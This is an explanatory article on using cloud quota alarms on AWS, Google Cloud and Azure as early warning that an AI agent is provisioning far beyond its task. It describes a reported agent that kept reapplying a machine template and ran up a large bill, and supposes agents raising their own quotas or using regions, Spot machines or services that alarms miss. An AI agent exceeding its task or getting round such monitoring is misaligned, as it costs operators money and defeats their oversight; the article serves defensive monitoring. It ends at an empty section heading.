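# Cloud quota alarms as early warning of runaway provisioning by AI agents

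## Quotas, usage metrics and agents that create cloud resources

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out computers over the internet and set quotas, which limit how much each customer may run at one time. They also show customers how much of each quota they are using, and customers can set alarms on that figure. Administrators have mostly used these alarms to avoid reaching their quotas. Now that AI agents create cloud machines too, the alarms have another possible use, because a sudden rise in the number of running machines may be the first visible sign that an agent has gone far beyond its task.

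### How an agent creates a machine

Customers mostly rent virtual machines, which are software-defined computers that share a physical server with others. AWS and Google Cloud call each one an instance. Customers create instances through an API, a set of commands that programs send to each other over a network. Each command carries credentials, such as a secret key, that identify the caller and determine what the caller may do. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop, where it picks an action, carries it out with a software tool, and uses the result to pick the next one. An agent with cloud credentials can create machines with the same commands an administrator uses.

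Providers now supply ready-made tools for agents, mostly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside software. In May 2026, AWS made generally available an MCP server that lets an agent call any AWS API through a single tool (AWS, 2026). Google Cloud runs an MCP server for Compute Engine, its virtual machine service, that includes a tool named create_instance. Users of the Claude models can add Anthropic's *Google Compute Engine* connector, which has tools to create, start, stop and delete virtual machines.

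RunInstances, the AWS command for launching virtual machines in its EC2 service, takes a minimum and a maximum number of instances, so changing a digit or two in one field can make a call start hundreds of machines instead of one. For customers who want 500 instances, AWS's *RunInstances* page recommends five requests of 100 each, because smaller batches launch faster. An agent can also write a template, a file that lists machines, networks and other resources, and use AWS's CloudFormation service to create everything on the list. Applying the same template again under a new name creates a second copy of everything. AWS (2026) launched more than 40 "skills", or packaged procedures, for coding agents, which cover writing these templates among other tasks.

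AWS starts charging when the machine reaches the running state. It bills by the second, with a one-minute minimum, even if the machine sits idle and nobody connects to it, as AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes* page explains. Billing for the machine ends when someone or something stops it or terminates it (deletes it permanently). The machines keep running even if the agent finishes its task, crashes or loses track of what it launched. After a machine is stopped, AWS still bills for the attached disks. Even after termination, AWS by default deletes only the disk the machine started from and keeps any others.

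Runaway provisioning is resource creation that continues well beyond what the task needs or the operator intended. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes a May 2026 incident in which an agent assigned to scan the hobbyist network DN42 kept reapplying a template for five large machines. Its operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged $6,531.30 to a card.

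### What a quota counts

Cloud providers apply quotas to the unit that holds a customer's resources, which is called an account in AWS, a project in Google Cloud and a subscription in Azure. Many quotas also apply separately to each region, a group of data centers in one part of the world that the customer picks when creating a resource. Google Cloud also has global quotas and quotas for zones, which are subdivisions of regions. Usage in one region doesn't count toward a regional quota in another, so if an agent launches machines in two regions, an alarm on one region's quota will miss the machines in the other.

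In Google Cloud, allocation quotas limit how much of a resource a project can hold, such as 100 virtual machines. Rate quotas limit how much it can consume in a given period, such as 1,000 requests a day, and concurrent quotas limit how many long operations can run at once. A rate quota resets when its period ends, while an allocation quota frees up when the customer deletes resources. Allocation quotas are the ones to monitor for runaway provisioning, because a caller that requests a hundred machines at a time can build an enormous fleet while staying far below any limit on requests.

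Machines differ in size, so AWS counts most of them by virtual processor, or vCPU. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* gives the example of a 256-vCPU quota, which allows 32 machines with 8 vCPUs each or 16 machines with 16. ("On-Demand" is the ordinary way of renting, with no long-term commitment.) Each family of machines has its own quota. In AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, the default is 5 vCPUs for the standard families and 0 for the families with GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. With defaults like these, a runaway agent in a new account could do little damage with virtual machines, and none with GPU machines, until someone obtained a higher quota. But AWS also raises EC2 quotas automatically as a customer's usage grows, so a busy, long-established account may have a quota high enough for an agent to create a very large number of machines by mistake.

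Running machines, which are the ones AWS bills by the second, count toward these AWS quotas, while machines that are starting up, stopping or stopped do not. Quota usage is therefore a reasonable but rough measure of how fast a customer is running up machine charges. It is rough because a vCPU can cost much more in one kind of machine than in another, and because reserved capacity counts toward the quota even when it is unused.

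Google Cloud also shares a project's quota across all the applications in the project, and AWS adds up all of an account's machines in a region. Google Cloud's *Use the Compute Engine remote MCP server* page recommends a separate identity for agents, which helps control what they may do but does not give them a separate quota. If an agent shares an account with a busy website, their machines are counted together. The count is a much clearer signal of the agent's activity when the agent has its own account or project.

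### Utilization, alarms and a small example

A usage metric is a time series, published by the provider, of how much of a resource is in use. On AWS these series appear in CloudWatch, the company's monitoring service, and AWS's *CloudWatch usage metrics* (2025) page gives the collection interval as one minute. Quota utilization is current usage as a percentage of the quota:

utilization = (usage ÷ quota) × 100

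Suppose an AWS account has a quota of 100 vCPUs in one region and is using 60 of them, so its utilization is 60%. A quota alarm notifies someone or starts an action when usage or utilization crosses a threshold, and this account has one set at 80%. An agent starts launching machines with 8 vCPUs each. After two launches, the account is using 76 vCPUs, which is still below the threshold. The third launch brings usage to 84 and crosses it. The fifth brings usage to 100, and AWS refuses the sixth.

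If the agent had launched the five machines with a single call, utilization would have gone from 60% to 100% almost at once. The alarm would still fire, but the quota would already be full.

A billing alert fires when recorded or forecast cost reaches an amount the customer has chosen. The provider must first turn usage into cost, and InfoQ puts the lag in AWS's billing data at up to 24 hours. A quota alarm is appealing because it skips this step. It tracks machines rather than dollars, so it can reveal them while the first hour's charges are still building up.

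### What quota alarms were built for

In November 2019, AWS introduced usage metrics and quota alarms as a way for customers to manage their quotas "proactively" (AWS, 2019). The concern was that a growing business's next launch would fail because its account had hit a limit nobody was watching. The purpose has changed little since. AWS's *Service Quotas and Amazon CloudWatch alarms* says an alarm can help "if you need to request a quota increase". AWS's *REL01-BP04 Monitor and manage quotas*, part of the company's advice on building reliable systems, warns against setting alarms without a process for responding to them, where responding means changing the quota.

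Cloud quotas are partly meant to protect customers. AWS's *Service Limits* (2020) listed unexpected excessive provisioning first among the things that limits guard against, followed by malicious attempts to inflate a customer's bill. AWS's current reliability advice, *REL01-BP01 Aware of service quotas and constraints*, describes quotas as guardrails against accidentally provisioning more than the customer needs. Microsoft likewise lists "mistaken consumption" among the things Azure quotas protect customers from. Relying on a quota to contain a faulty agent is therefore consistent with its purpose. Existing advice and software mostly treat a quota alarm as a reason to raise the limit, so treating it as evidence of a fault is new.

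Much of that software now raises the limit by itself. AWS introduced Service Quotas Automatic Management in October 2025 (Wittig, 2026, *How to Monitor and Auto Adjust AWS Service Quotas?*). The following month, AWS (2025) announced that the feature could also adjust quotas automatically, to spare customers interruptions "due to quota exhaustion". Customers must opt in and choose one of two modes. In the mode that only notifies, AWS sends a message at 80% utilization and another at 95%. In the mode that also adjusts quotas, crossing 80% triggers a request for a larger quota, and the first message about usage comes at 95% (AWS, *Service Quotas Automatic Management*). This is convenient for a growing business, but someone monitoring an agent loses the earlier of the two warnings, and the agent may get a larger quota.

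Google Cloud's equivalent is the quota adjuster. Once a customer enables it, it tries to raise any quota it covers whose peak usage has come close to the limit, typically by 10 to 20%. It covers many processor and GPU quotas, and Google Cloud states that it never lowers a quota. An increase also affects any alarm set as a percentage of the quota. In the example above, raising the quota from 100 to 120 vCPUs while 84 are in use lowers utilization from 84% to 70%, so an alarm set at 80% would clear even though all the agent's machines were still running.

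AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management* suggests automatic increase requests for critical workloads, but tells customers to test the automation carefully because of the risk of "runaway action such as a growth feedback loop". Such a loop could form if an agent launches machines whenever it can and the automation keeps requesting higher quotas. The agent might even request the increases itself, since customers can request them by API, AWS often approves small ones automatically, and an agent with broad permissions can call that API. It may have reason to do so when a launch is refused, because the refusal obstructs its task and the remedies in AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas* page are to reduce usage or to ask for more.

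An operator who wants the alarm to catch a runaway agent therefore needs a different setup from one who is worried about capacity. To keep the limit fixed, the operator should leave automatic increases off where the provider allows it (on Google Cloud, a manual cap on a quota stops the adjuster from changing it) and deny the agent permission to request more. Whoever receives the alarm should find out whether anyone intended the growth before considering a higher quota.

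The threshold should probably change too. A capacity alarm should be near the quota, because launches begin to fail there. A useful threshold for runaway provisioning is slightly above the highest usage the operator expects, regardless of the quota. If an account normally uses 60 vCPUs and has a quota of 1,000, an alarm at 80% of the quota won't go off until usage reaches 800 vCPUs, more than thirteen times the normal level.

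### Refusing, reporting and stopping

An account with a quota and an alarm can still get a runaway bill, because a quota only makes the provider refuse new launches that would exceed it. This works at any hour without anyone's attention, and it can be strict. In Google Cloud's own example, a project has 99 of its 100 permitted machines, and a request for ten more fails entirely, although one more would have fitted. But refusal has no effect on machines that already exist. Once the agent in the earlier example has filled its quota, the account keeps running 100 vCPUs, 40 more than it needs, which wastes 960 vCPU-hours a day until someone intervenes. Microsoft notes that Azure costs arise from the resources in use, not from the quota. A quota of 100 vCPUs therefore limits how fast the customer can lose money on those machines, but not the total loss.

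An alarm does not change anything in the account by itself. It only notifies someone that usage is high, and a message sent overnight may go unread until morning. The charges continue until a person or a program stops or deletes the running machines. If the agent is still active, the response also has to cut off its ability to launch replacements, because each deleted machine frees room under the quota for another. AWS says its Quota Monitor tool sends warnings so that customers can either request increases or shut down resources before reaching the quota. AWS is retiring the tool in December 2026 and pointing customers to Automatic Management, whose built-in actions are to notify and to request more quota, though customers can connect its events to their own automation.

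A response can begin only after a person or system detects the problem, so the value of a quota alarm depends mainly on how much earlier it gives notice than a bill would. That lead time is very different for an agent that adds a machine every few minutes than for one that fills its quota with a single call. An agent that spends money on something no compute quota covers may never set off the alarm.

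## How AWS measures usage against a quota

On AWS, an alarm on running machines tracks the number of vCPUs in use in a region. EC2 sends this number to CloudWatch, which divides it by the account's quota and compares the result with a threshold. The settings and gaps at each step determine whether a runaway agent would set off the alarm.

### From a running machine to a data point

EC2 publishes the count as a metric named ResourceCount, in a group of metrics called AWS/Usage. Other AWS services publish metrics with the same name, so each series has labels, called "dimensions", that identify what it counts. AWS's *CloudWatch metrics that are available for your instances* lists four dimensions for EC2's series. Service is always EC2, Type is always Resource, and Resource is always vCPU. Class varies and identifies a group of machine families.

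Suppose an agent launches an m5.2xlarge, a general-purpose machine with 8 vCPUs. While the machine is running, it adds 8 to the series whose Class is Standard/OnDemand.

EC2 also publishes a metric called CPUUtilization, which is easy to confuse with quota utilization but measures how busy one machine's processors are. A hundred forgotten 8-vCPU machines would take up 800 vCPUs of quota with CPUUtilization close to zero, so an alarm on high CPUUtilization would miss them.

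For ResourceCount, AWS recommends the Maximum statistic, which is the highest value in each one-minute period. The choice matters more if an operator sets a longer period. If that period contains readings of 60, 60, 60, 60 and 100 vCPUs, the maximum is 100. The average is 68, which hides the jump, and the sum is 340, which counts the same machines repeatedly. Sum is the right statistic for CallCount, another metric in AWS/Usage, because CallCount measures how many times an account calls an API.

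AWS documents six classes for EC2, all for On-Demand machines. The descriptions of the specialized chips below come from an AWS announcement of similar limits for its regions in China (AWS, 2020).

| Class | Machines it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Standard/OnDemand | Types whose names start with A, C, D, H, I, M, R, T or Z, which include most ordinary servers |
| F/OnDemand | Machines with FPGAs, chips that customers can rewire for a particular task |
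| G/OnDemand | Machines with GPUs for graphics-intensive work |
| Inf/OnDemand | Machines with Inferentia, AWS's own chip for running trained AI models |
| P/OnDemand | Machines with GPUs for general-purpose computing, including AI training |
| X/OnDemand | Machines with unusually large memory |

### Why GPU machines appear as vCPUs

None of these series counts GPUs. AWS used to limit the number of machines a customer could run, but replaced those limits with vCPU limits to make them simpler to manage (AWS, 2020). For a GPU machine, AWS counts the ordinary processors that run its operating system and supply its GPUs with data.

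The metric counts vCPUs, so an operator who wants the number of GPUs has to convert it. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances* lists the p6-b200.48xlarge with eight GPUs and 192 vCPUs, so launching one raises the P/OnDemand count by 192, or 24 per GPU. The ratio differs between machines. AWS's *Accelerated computing Amazon EC2 instance types* lists the P6e-gb200.36xlarge with four GPUs and 144 vCPUs, or 36 per GPU. The operator therefore has to know which machines the account uses to work out how many GPUs are running.

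GPU machines are so large that a percentage alarm can give no warning. Suppose an account has a P quota of 384 vCPUs, enough for two p6-b200.48xlarge machines. The first machine brings utilization to 50% and the second brings it to 100%, so an alarm set at 80% would fire only when the quota was already full. If the account normally runs no GPU machines, an alarm that fires when P usage rises above zero would work better.

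### Building the 80% alarm

To calculate utilization, CloudWatch needs the quota as well as the usage. AWS (2019) added a function for this, SERVICE_QUOTA, which retrieves the account's current quota for whatever a usage metric measures. If m1 stands for the usage metric, this expression gives utilization as a percentage:

m1/SERVICE_QUOTA(m1)*100

The steps for turning this expression into an alarm, adapted here from AWS's *Visualizing your service quotas and setting alarms*, take a few minutes in the CloudWatch console:

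1. Switch to the region to monitor. Under Metrics, choose Usage and then By AWS Resource, and select the EC2 vCPU series for the class, such as Standard/OnDemand.
2. On the Graphed metrics tab, check that the series has the label m1, the Maximum statistic and a one-minute period.
3. Add a math expression and enter m1/SERVICE_QUOTA(m1)*100. The graph now shows utilization.
4. Click the bell icon on the expression's row. Choose a static threshold, the condition "Greater" and the value 80.
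5. Choose a topic in SNS, the AWS service that passes messages on to email addresses, phones or programs. Then name the alarm and create it.

"Greater" means utilization of exactly 80% doesn't trigger the alarm. How soon the alarm fires once utilization passes 80% depends on other settings, such as how many periods in a row must exceed the threshold.

Operators can also create an alarm in fewer steps in the AWS Service Quotas console, by choosing a quota, a threshold and a name. The console form has no field for whom to notify, and AWS directs customers to CloudWatch to add a notification. Until they do, the alarm changes state without sending a message.

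Each alarm covers one class in one region. Six classes in four regions need 24 alarms, and an operator who gives every agent its own account needs another set for each account. CloudWatch makes this easier by letting a company link many accounts to one monitoring account, where staff can graph quotas and set alarms for all of them. This also improves security, because an agent whose credentials work only in its own account can't delete an alarm in the monitoring account.

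### When the quota rises

SERVICE_QUOTA always retrieves the latest quota, so each quota increase lowers utilization and can clear a percentage alarm that has already gone off. In the table below, an account normally uses 60 vCPUs. An agent adds machines with 8 vCPUs each, and AWS raises the quota twice, to 150 and then to 200. One alarm is set at 80% of the quota and another at 70 vCPUs.

| Event | vCPUs in use | Quota | Utilization | Alarm at 80% | Alarm at 70 vCPUs |
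| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal use | 60 | 100 | 60% | Clear | Clear |
| Agent has added 3 machines | 84 | 100 | 84% | On | On |
| AWS raises the quota | 84 | 150 | 56% | Clear | On |
| Agent has added 8 machines | 124 | 150 | 83% | On | On |
| AWS raises the quota again | 124 | 200 | 62% | Clear | On |
| Agent has added 12 machines | 156 | 200 | 78% | Clear | On |

By the last row, the account is running 2.6 times its normal number of vCPUs, but the dashboard would show the percentage alarm as clear, as it did before the agent started.

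AWS can automatically raise EC2 quotas without a human request, even if the customer hasn't opted into Automatic Management. AWS doesn't appear to publish its criteria for these increases, according to a reply in *description of automatic increase of spot instance quotas*, a thread on AWS's question-and-answer forum. An operator therefore can't predict whether an agent's growing usage will lead to a higher quota.

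Automatic Management can also lead to quota increases. Its auto-adjust mode requests an increase at 80% utilization and can request another at 95%, without opening a support case. AWS doesn't guarantee approval, and only some quotas are eligible. Wittig tested the feature by creating 50 APIs in AppSync, another AWS service, to fill a quota, but no increase followed. The test didn't involve EC2's vCPU quotas, so it remains unclear whether the feature reliably raises them. Customers can exclude individual quotas, so an operator worried about agents could exclude the vCPU quotas and still use the feature for other services.

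The feature is also a poor substitute for a CloudWatch alarm. AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions* promises notifications "typically" within an hour of reaching a threshold, but Wittig found that detection took one to three hours. Customers can't change the 80% and 95% thresholds. Notification names can also mislead. If a quota supports automatic adjustment, AWS sends APPROACHING_THRESHOLD even when utilization has reached 100%, so a program that waits for THRESHOLD_BREACH would never react.

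To handle a changing quota, the operator sets a second alarm on the vCPU count itself. The steps are the same, except that the operator clicks the bell on the row for m1 and enters a number of vCPUs, such as 70 in the example. Raising the quota does not turn this alarm off, but someone has to remember to update the threshold whenever the account's legitimate usage grows.

CloudWatch notifies the SNS topic when an alarm on the count switches on, so if usage passes 70 vCPUs and keeps climbing to 700, the operator gets one message near the start and may take it for a small overrun. Further alarms at, say, 150 and 300 vCPUs would show that usage was still growing. For customers who find it hard to choose a fixed number, AWS also suggests CloudWatch's anomaly detection, which looks for unusual changes in a metric.

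### Machines and quotas the metrics miss

AWS lists ten quotas for On-Demand EC2 machines, but four of them (DL, HPC, High Memory and Trn) have no match among the six documented classes. The DL and Trn families carry chips designed for AI work, so an agent that trains models might well choose them. A smaller uncertainty is whether the G class includes VT machines, which process video. They share a quota with the G family, but AWS describes the G class as covering only types whose names start with G.

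Spot machines are a bigger gap in the alarm's coverage. AWS rents out these spare machines at a discount and can take them back at short notice. They have their own vCPU limits for each group of families, as AWS's *Spot Instance Limits* explains, so they don't add to the On-Demand counts. An agent told to keep costs down could reasonably choose Spot, and an alarm on Standard/OnDemand wouldn't go off however many Spot machines the agent launched.

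EC2 seems to publish Spot usage even though its list of classes omits Spot. The code of awslimitchecker, an open-source tool for monitoring AWS limits, reads Spot usage from CloudWatch under class names such as Standard/Spot. An operator can look for these series after running a Spot machine and set alarms on any that appear, though AWS could change an undocumented metric without notice. AWS's *Organizing your data in Capacity Manager* describes a slower, documented alternative, a Spot usage metric that produces one data point an hour.

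Agents can also rent processors outside EC2. Fargate, an AWS service that runs packaged programs on machines the customer doesn't manage, publishes its own vCPU counts in AWS/Usage. AWS documents On-Demand and Spot classes for it. An operator who lets an agent use Fargate needs separate alarms for that usage.

A percentage alarm needs a usage metric that works with SERVICE_QUOTA, and only some do. AWS's quota API can help identify them. According to AWS's *MetricInfo* (2019), the information about a quota can include the name and dimensions of its usage metric and the statistic AWS recommends. These fields are optional, so a quota without them is worth investigating. The most direct test is to enter the SERVICE_QUOTA expression in CloudWatch and see whether it returns a value. If it doesn't, an alarm on the raw count may still work.

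SERVICE_QUOTA can also return the wrong quota. For Classic Load Balancers, AWS's metrics have compared usage with the default limit instead of the account's actual limit. With that error, an account using 30 load balancers after its limit was raised from 20 to 100 would show 150% utilization instead of 30%. Operators can catch such errors by comparing the quota on the CloudWatch graph with the "Applied quota value" in the Service Quotas console.

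Usage metrics exist only for resources that an account uses. An operator may therefore be unable to set an alarm in advance for a class or region the account has never used, and an agent that launches its first machines there would not trigger an alarm. Denying the agent permission to launch machines in regions it doesn't need is safer.

### Trusted Advisor's limit checks

AWS customers may already have another quota warning in Trusted Advisor, a service that inspects an account and recommends changes. It has about 50 limit checks, including one for On-Demand machines in EC2. A check turns yellow when usage reaches 80% of the limit and red at 100%, and customers don't have to write any expressions.

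These checks are too slow to catch a runaway agent. According to Towards the Cloud's *how to use aws trusted advisor*, Trusted Advisor refreshes them automatically once a week on paid support plans, and on the free plan a person has to click a button for each check. Customers can refresh more often, and AWS allows it every five minutes in its China regions, but AWS warns that the quota and usage figures can take up to 24 hours to reflect a change. An agent launching an 8-vCPU machine every ten minutes could add 1,152 vCPUs in those 24 hours if the quota allowed it.

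Customers on paid plans can set CloudWatch alarms on Trusted Advisor's figures through a metric called ServiceLimitUsage. CloudWatch stores this metric only in AWS's Northern Virginia region, whichever region the machines are in. The alarms have the same delay as the Trusted Advisor checks they rely on. The delay affects both the usage and quota figures, so Trusted Advisor may briefly show utilization above 100% after a quota increase.

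The checks are more useful for periodic reviews of the other resources they cover, such as disk storage, databases and load balancers. An agent can create many of these without adding to EC2's vCPU count.

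## How Google Cloud and Azure measure usage against a quota

Google Cloud and Azure customers can also set alarms on quota usage, but an alarm modeled on the AWS one would have large gaps. Google Cloud splits its quota data between two groups of metrics and gives most machine families their own quota. Azure checks usage every few minutes and includes stopped machines in its count.

### Google Cloud's two groups of quota metrics

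According to Google Cloud's *Chart and monitor quota metrics*, Google Cloud services send quota data to Cloud Monitoring, Google's equivalent of CloudWatch, in two forms. "Consumer quotas" share one group of metrics, whose names begin with serviceruntime.googleapis.com/quota. One of these metrics, allocation/usage, records the usage of every allocation quota in the group, from disk space to processors. Its quota_metric label identifies the quota that each time series measures, such as compute.googleapis.com/cpus for the basic processor quota.

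Each "resource-specific quota", such as the one on machines per virtual network, has its own usage, limit and exceeded metrics, which record the amount in use, the quota, and attempts to go over it. An operator can tell whether a quota is resource-specific or a consumer quota by adding the "Monitored resource" column to the Quotas & System Limits page in the console. The column is empty for consumer quotas.

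A query on one group of quotas doesn't cover the other. In May 2026 the Norwegian retailer Coop exceeded a resource-specific quota on network routes. Google Cloud dropped some of the routes without an alert, and a couple of production services went down. Coop's *Automating GCP quota monitoring across multiple projects* counts more than 370 resource-specific quota metrics across 28 services, so the company wrote a script to generate the queries. An operator who is only monitoring an agent needs far fewer queries, but some important GPU quotas are resource-specific.

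A few Google Cloud services, including App Engine and the database service Cloud SQL, publish no quota metrics, according to *Set up quota alerts and monitoring*. An agent could therefore create one database after another in Cloud SQL without triggering a quota alarm.

### The 75% example

The quickest way to set an alarm is to choose "Create usage alert" next to a quota in the console. For more control, Google Cloud recommends PromQL, a language for querying time series. One of its examples fires when a project uses more than 75% of its CPU quota in any region. Here is the same query with the older, shorter style of metric names:

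```
max by (location, project_id, quota_metric) (
  serviceruntime_googleapis_com:quota_allocation_usage{
    service="compute.googleapis.com",
    monitored_resource="consumer_quota"}
)
/
min by (location, project_id, quota_metric) (
  serviceruntime_googleapis_com:quota_limit{
    limit_name="CPUS-per-project-region",
    service="compute.googleapis.com",
    monitored_resource="consumer_quota"}
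)
> 0.75
```

The part above the division sign collects usage for every Compute Engine consumer quota, including those for disks and network addresses. It produces one figure for each combination of location, project and quota. If several series share those labels, `max` keeps the highest value.

The denominator selects only limits named CPUS-per-project-region. PromQL divides two series only when their labels match, and disk usage has no matching limit here, so the result includes only the CPU quota. The filter has to be on the limit because the usage metric has no limit_name label.

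A region using 84 of 100 vCPUs gives a ratio of 0.84. The last line keeps only ratios above 0.75, and each region above that threshold opens its own incident.

The query covers all regions because it doesn't name one, whereas an AWS alarm covers only a single region. When an agent launches its first machine in a new region, this creates a new usage series that the existing query can include.

One Google Cloud project can also run the alarm for many others. Google Cloud's *Cloud Monitoring quotas and limits* lists 375 as the officially supported number of projects in one monitoring view. As on AWS, an operator can therefore keep the alarm in a project that the agent can't access.

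### Machines the example misses

The example's CPU quota covers only two machine families, N1 and E2. Google Cloud counts other machines separately:

| Machines | Quota that covers them |
| --- | --- |
| N1 and E2 | CPUS |
| N2, C2, C3 and several others | One quota per family, such as N2_CPUS |
| N4, C4 and other newer families | CPUS_PER_VM_FAMILY, with a separate limit for each family |
| A3, A4, G2 and G4, which have GPUs | GPU quotas only |

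An agent could therefore launch a hundred N2 machines without affecting the result of the 75% query. Removing the limit_name filter partly fixes this by extending the query to every Compute Engine consumer quota. The alarm will then also fire on disk and network address quotas, which may be useful because an agent can create too many of those as well. The newer machine families under CPUS_PER_VM_FAMILY probably still need a resource-specific query.

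Google Cloud also has a quota on the number of machines in a region, whatever their family and whether or not they are running. It automatically sets this quota at ten times the regular CPU quota, so a percentage alarm would fire far too late. With a CPU quota of 100, the machine quota is 1,000, and an alarm at 75% would not fire until the project had more than 750 machines. An alarm on the number of machines works much better. If a project normally has 10 machines, an alarm at 15 would catch a runaway agent whichever machine family it used.

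Spot machines, which Google Cloud also calls preemptible, count toward the ordinary quotas until the project requests preemptible quota and Google Cloud grants it in a region. Spot machines in that region then count only toward its preemptible quotas, such as PREEMPTIBLE_CPUS. An alarm on an ordinary quota can therefore stop including Spot machines after a routine quota request.

### Monitoring GPUs

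Unlike AWS, Google Cloud counts the GPUs themselves. Older models have quotas with the model in the name, such as NVIDIA_T4_GPUS. Several newer ones, including the L4 and H100, come under a resource-specific quota called gpus_per_gpu_family, and a gpu_family label separates the models. If a project should never use these GPUs, a one-line query is enough:

```
compute_googleapis_com:quota_gpus_per_gpu_family_usage > 0
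```

To calculate a percentage, the operator divides usage by the matching limit metric and groups both by project, region and gpu_family. Coop found that the project label is resource_container in Google Cloud's list of labels but project_id in PromQL queries.

This query doesn't cover the older models, or Spot GPUs once a project has preemptible quota. Google Cloud has no standard quota for H200 and B200 GPUs, only quotas for preemptible machines and for customers who commit to a certain amount of use. New accounts and projects also have a global quota on GPUs of all types in all regions. An operator who finds a usage series for that quota could cover most of these cases with one alarm.

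### How fresh the usage figure is

Google Cloud's documentation is confusing about how often usage is measured. In one example, the company sets a window of 1,440 minutes (24 hours) for the allocation usage metric and says this matches the metric's sampling interval. If Google Cloud really measured usage only once a day, the metric would be useless for early warning.

Google Cloud samples allocation/usage every 60 seconds, according to its June 2026 list of metrics. If usage doesn't change, it repeats the last value at least every 24 hours. The 1,440 minutes in the guide therefore match the longest gap between data points when usage is unchanged. When an agent is adding machines, the reported usage should change within minutes.

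The entry for allocation/usage doesn't state how long data take to become visible after sampling, although many other entries do. Its data may still be delayed. Google Cloud's *Retention and latency of metric data* explains that such delays come from extra processing and can postpone an alarm. For the newer GPU quotas, Google Cloud states a delay of up to 150 seconds.

In practice, the data may arrive more slowly than the 60 seconds stated in the list. Across about 300 projects, Coop saw quota data points arrive every 5 to 15 minutes, with gaps. This is one company's experience, but it is a safer basis for planning than the stated figure. An operator can check by launching a test machine and timing how long the count takes to change.

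The gaps also made Coop's alarms unreliable. An alarm would fire when a data point arrived, clear when the next check found no data, and then fire again. Coop fixed this with a PromQL function, last_over_time, that returns the most recent value from the past six hours. A 23-hour window would be safer for catching a runaway agent. If the agent fills the quota and stops, usage stays constant, and Google Cloud promises to repeat a constant value only once a day. With a six-hour window, the alarm could clear while all the machines were still running. The longer window doesn't delay the alarm, because the function still returns the latest value.

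Google Cloud reports the quota limit as a separate metric, which it lists as sampled once a day, so a percentage alarm may keep using the old limit for up to a day after a quota increase. This does little harm here, since the old limit overstates utilization and keeps the alarm on.

### Why not to copy the 24-hour retest window

The same Google Cloud example also sets the retest window, which is how long usage must stay above the threshold before the alarm fires, to 24 hours. That delay would make the alarm useless as an early warning. Google Cloud's *Behavior of metric-based alerting policies* explains that every measurement in the window must be above the threshold, and a single one below it restarts the window.

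Suppose an agent pushes usage over the threshold at 9:00 on Monday. With a 24-hour retest window, the alarm can't alert the operator before 9:00 on Tuesday. If the agent deletes a few machines and usage dips below the threshold at 20:00 on Monday, the wait starts again, and the alarm can't fire before Tuesday evening.

The example also exceeds Google Cloud's own limit of 23 hours and 30 minutes for the rolling window and retest window combined, because it sets each to 24 hours. An operator who shortens them just enough to fit could still wait most of a day.

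The example monitors Google Cloud's identity service, where a day's delay may not matter. For machines, the retest window should be as short as possible. A window of zero gives the fastest response and suits an alarm on a plain count. For an alarm on a ratio, such as the 75% query, Google Cloud recommends a window at least twice the interval between checks, to avoid false alarms. PromQL alarms can run every 30 seconds, so a one-minute window is enough.

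### The quota/exceeded metric

Google Cloud also records when it refuses a request because of a quota. For consumer quotas, the quota/exceeded metric is either true or false. The GPU family quota has a version of this metric that counts the refused attempts. Google Cloud suggests an alarm that fires on any refusal, since these errors are normally unexpected.

An alarm on quota/exceeded gives late warning. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 vCPUs are in use and an agent adds 8-vCPU machines. An alarm at 80% usage fires after the third machine, but quota/exceeded records nothing until the agent requests a sixth. If the quota is 1,000 vCPUs and the agent stops at 900, quota/exceeded never records anything.

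An alarm on refused requests can catch attempts that usage alarms miss. If the agent asks for 50 eight-vCPU machines in a single all-or-nothing request, Google Cloud refuses the whole request and usage stays at 60, so only the refusal shows that the agent tried to create 400 vCPUs' worth of machines. The refusal is worth investigating even though it cost nothing, because the agent may go on to try a smaller request or another region.

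The metric also covers request-rate quotas, which can generate many harmless alerts, so Coop excluded refusals of read-only requests. An operator monitoring an agent can narrow the alerts further to processor, GPU and machine quotas.

### Azure's regional and family quotas

Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas* explains that Azure counts vCPUs in each region of a subscription against two types of quota, one for the regional total and one for each family of machine sizes. A new machine must fit within both. Azure also limits the number of machines in a region, but in Microsoft's sample output that limit is 10,000, too high to be much of a safeguard.

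The same sample shows why the regional total matters more for catching a runaway agent. A subscription is using 29 of its 100 vCPUs in the Central US region, spread over five families that each have a quota of 100. If an agent added 16 vCPUs in each of four families, the regional total would rise to 93%, but no family would exceed 24% of its own quota. An alarm set at 80% would therefore fire only if it tracked the regional total.

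Family quotas are still useful for monitoring GPUs. Azure counts a GPU machine's vCPUs against the quota for its machine family, so an operator can set a very low alarm threshold on a GPU family the subscription isn't supposed to use.

### Azure's usage alert rules

Azure has offered built-in quota alarms since late 2024. The operator opens Quotas in the Azure portal, chooses "Alert rules" and creates a rule by selecting a subscription, region, quota and percentage. *Azure Quota Alerts (Preview)* by rmmartins (2025), a post on Microsoft's community site, describes these steps and recommends starting with the regional vCPU quota.

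The threshold in that walkthrough is a percentage, so an operator who wants an alarm at a fixed number of vCPUs has to convert that number to a percentage of the quota. With a quota of 350 vCPUs, an alarm at 70 vCPUs needs a threshold of 20%. Someone has to redo the calculation whenever the quota changes.

The rule runs on a schedule, every 15 minutes in the post's example. Microsoft's *Monitoring & alerting guide* suggests every 5 to 15 minutes. If an agent starts provisioning just after a check, the rule cannot detect it until the next one.

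Each rule also needs a managed identity, an account that Azure creates for software, to read the subscription's quota data. The operator must give this identity the Reader role on the subscription. This step is easy to forget, so a good test is to set the threshold below current usage and check that the rule fires.

The data come from Azure Resource Graph, a searchable index of a customer's resources. Azure copies compute quota usage into it from the compute service, according to Suregaunkar (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's question-and-answer site. The index does not include network quotas.

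Because the index is a copy, it can be out of date. Microsoft's *Azure Resources Graph (ARG) GET/LIST API* warns of this and recommends falling back on the service's own API when accuracy matters. Microsoft doesn't appear to publish a maximum delay for quota data, so a rule that runs every five minutes may be reading figures more than five minutes old. An operator who needs fresher data can write a small program to call the compute service directly. The call in Microsoft's *Usage* reference returns the current usage and limits for one region.

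The alert rules were still in preview (not fully released) when the post appeared in August 2025, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have announced a full release since. Until it does, an operator should have a second alarm that doesn't depend on the rules.

### Stopped machines that Azure still counts

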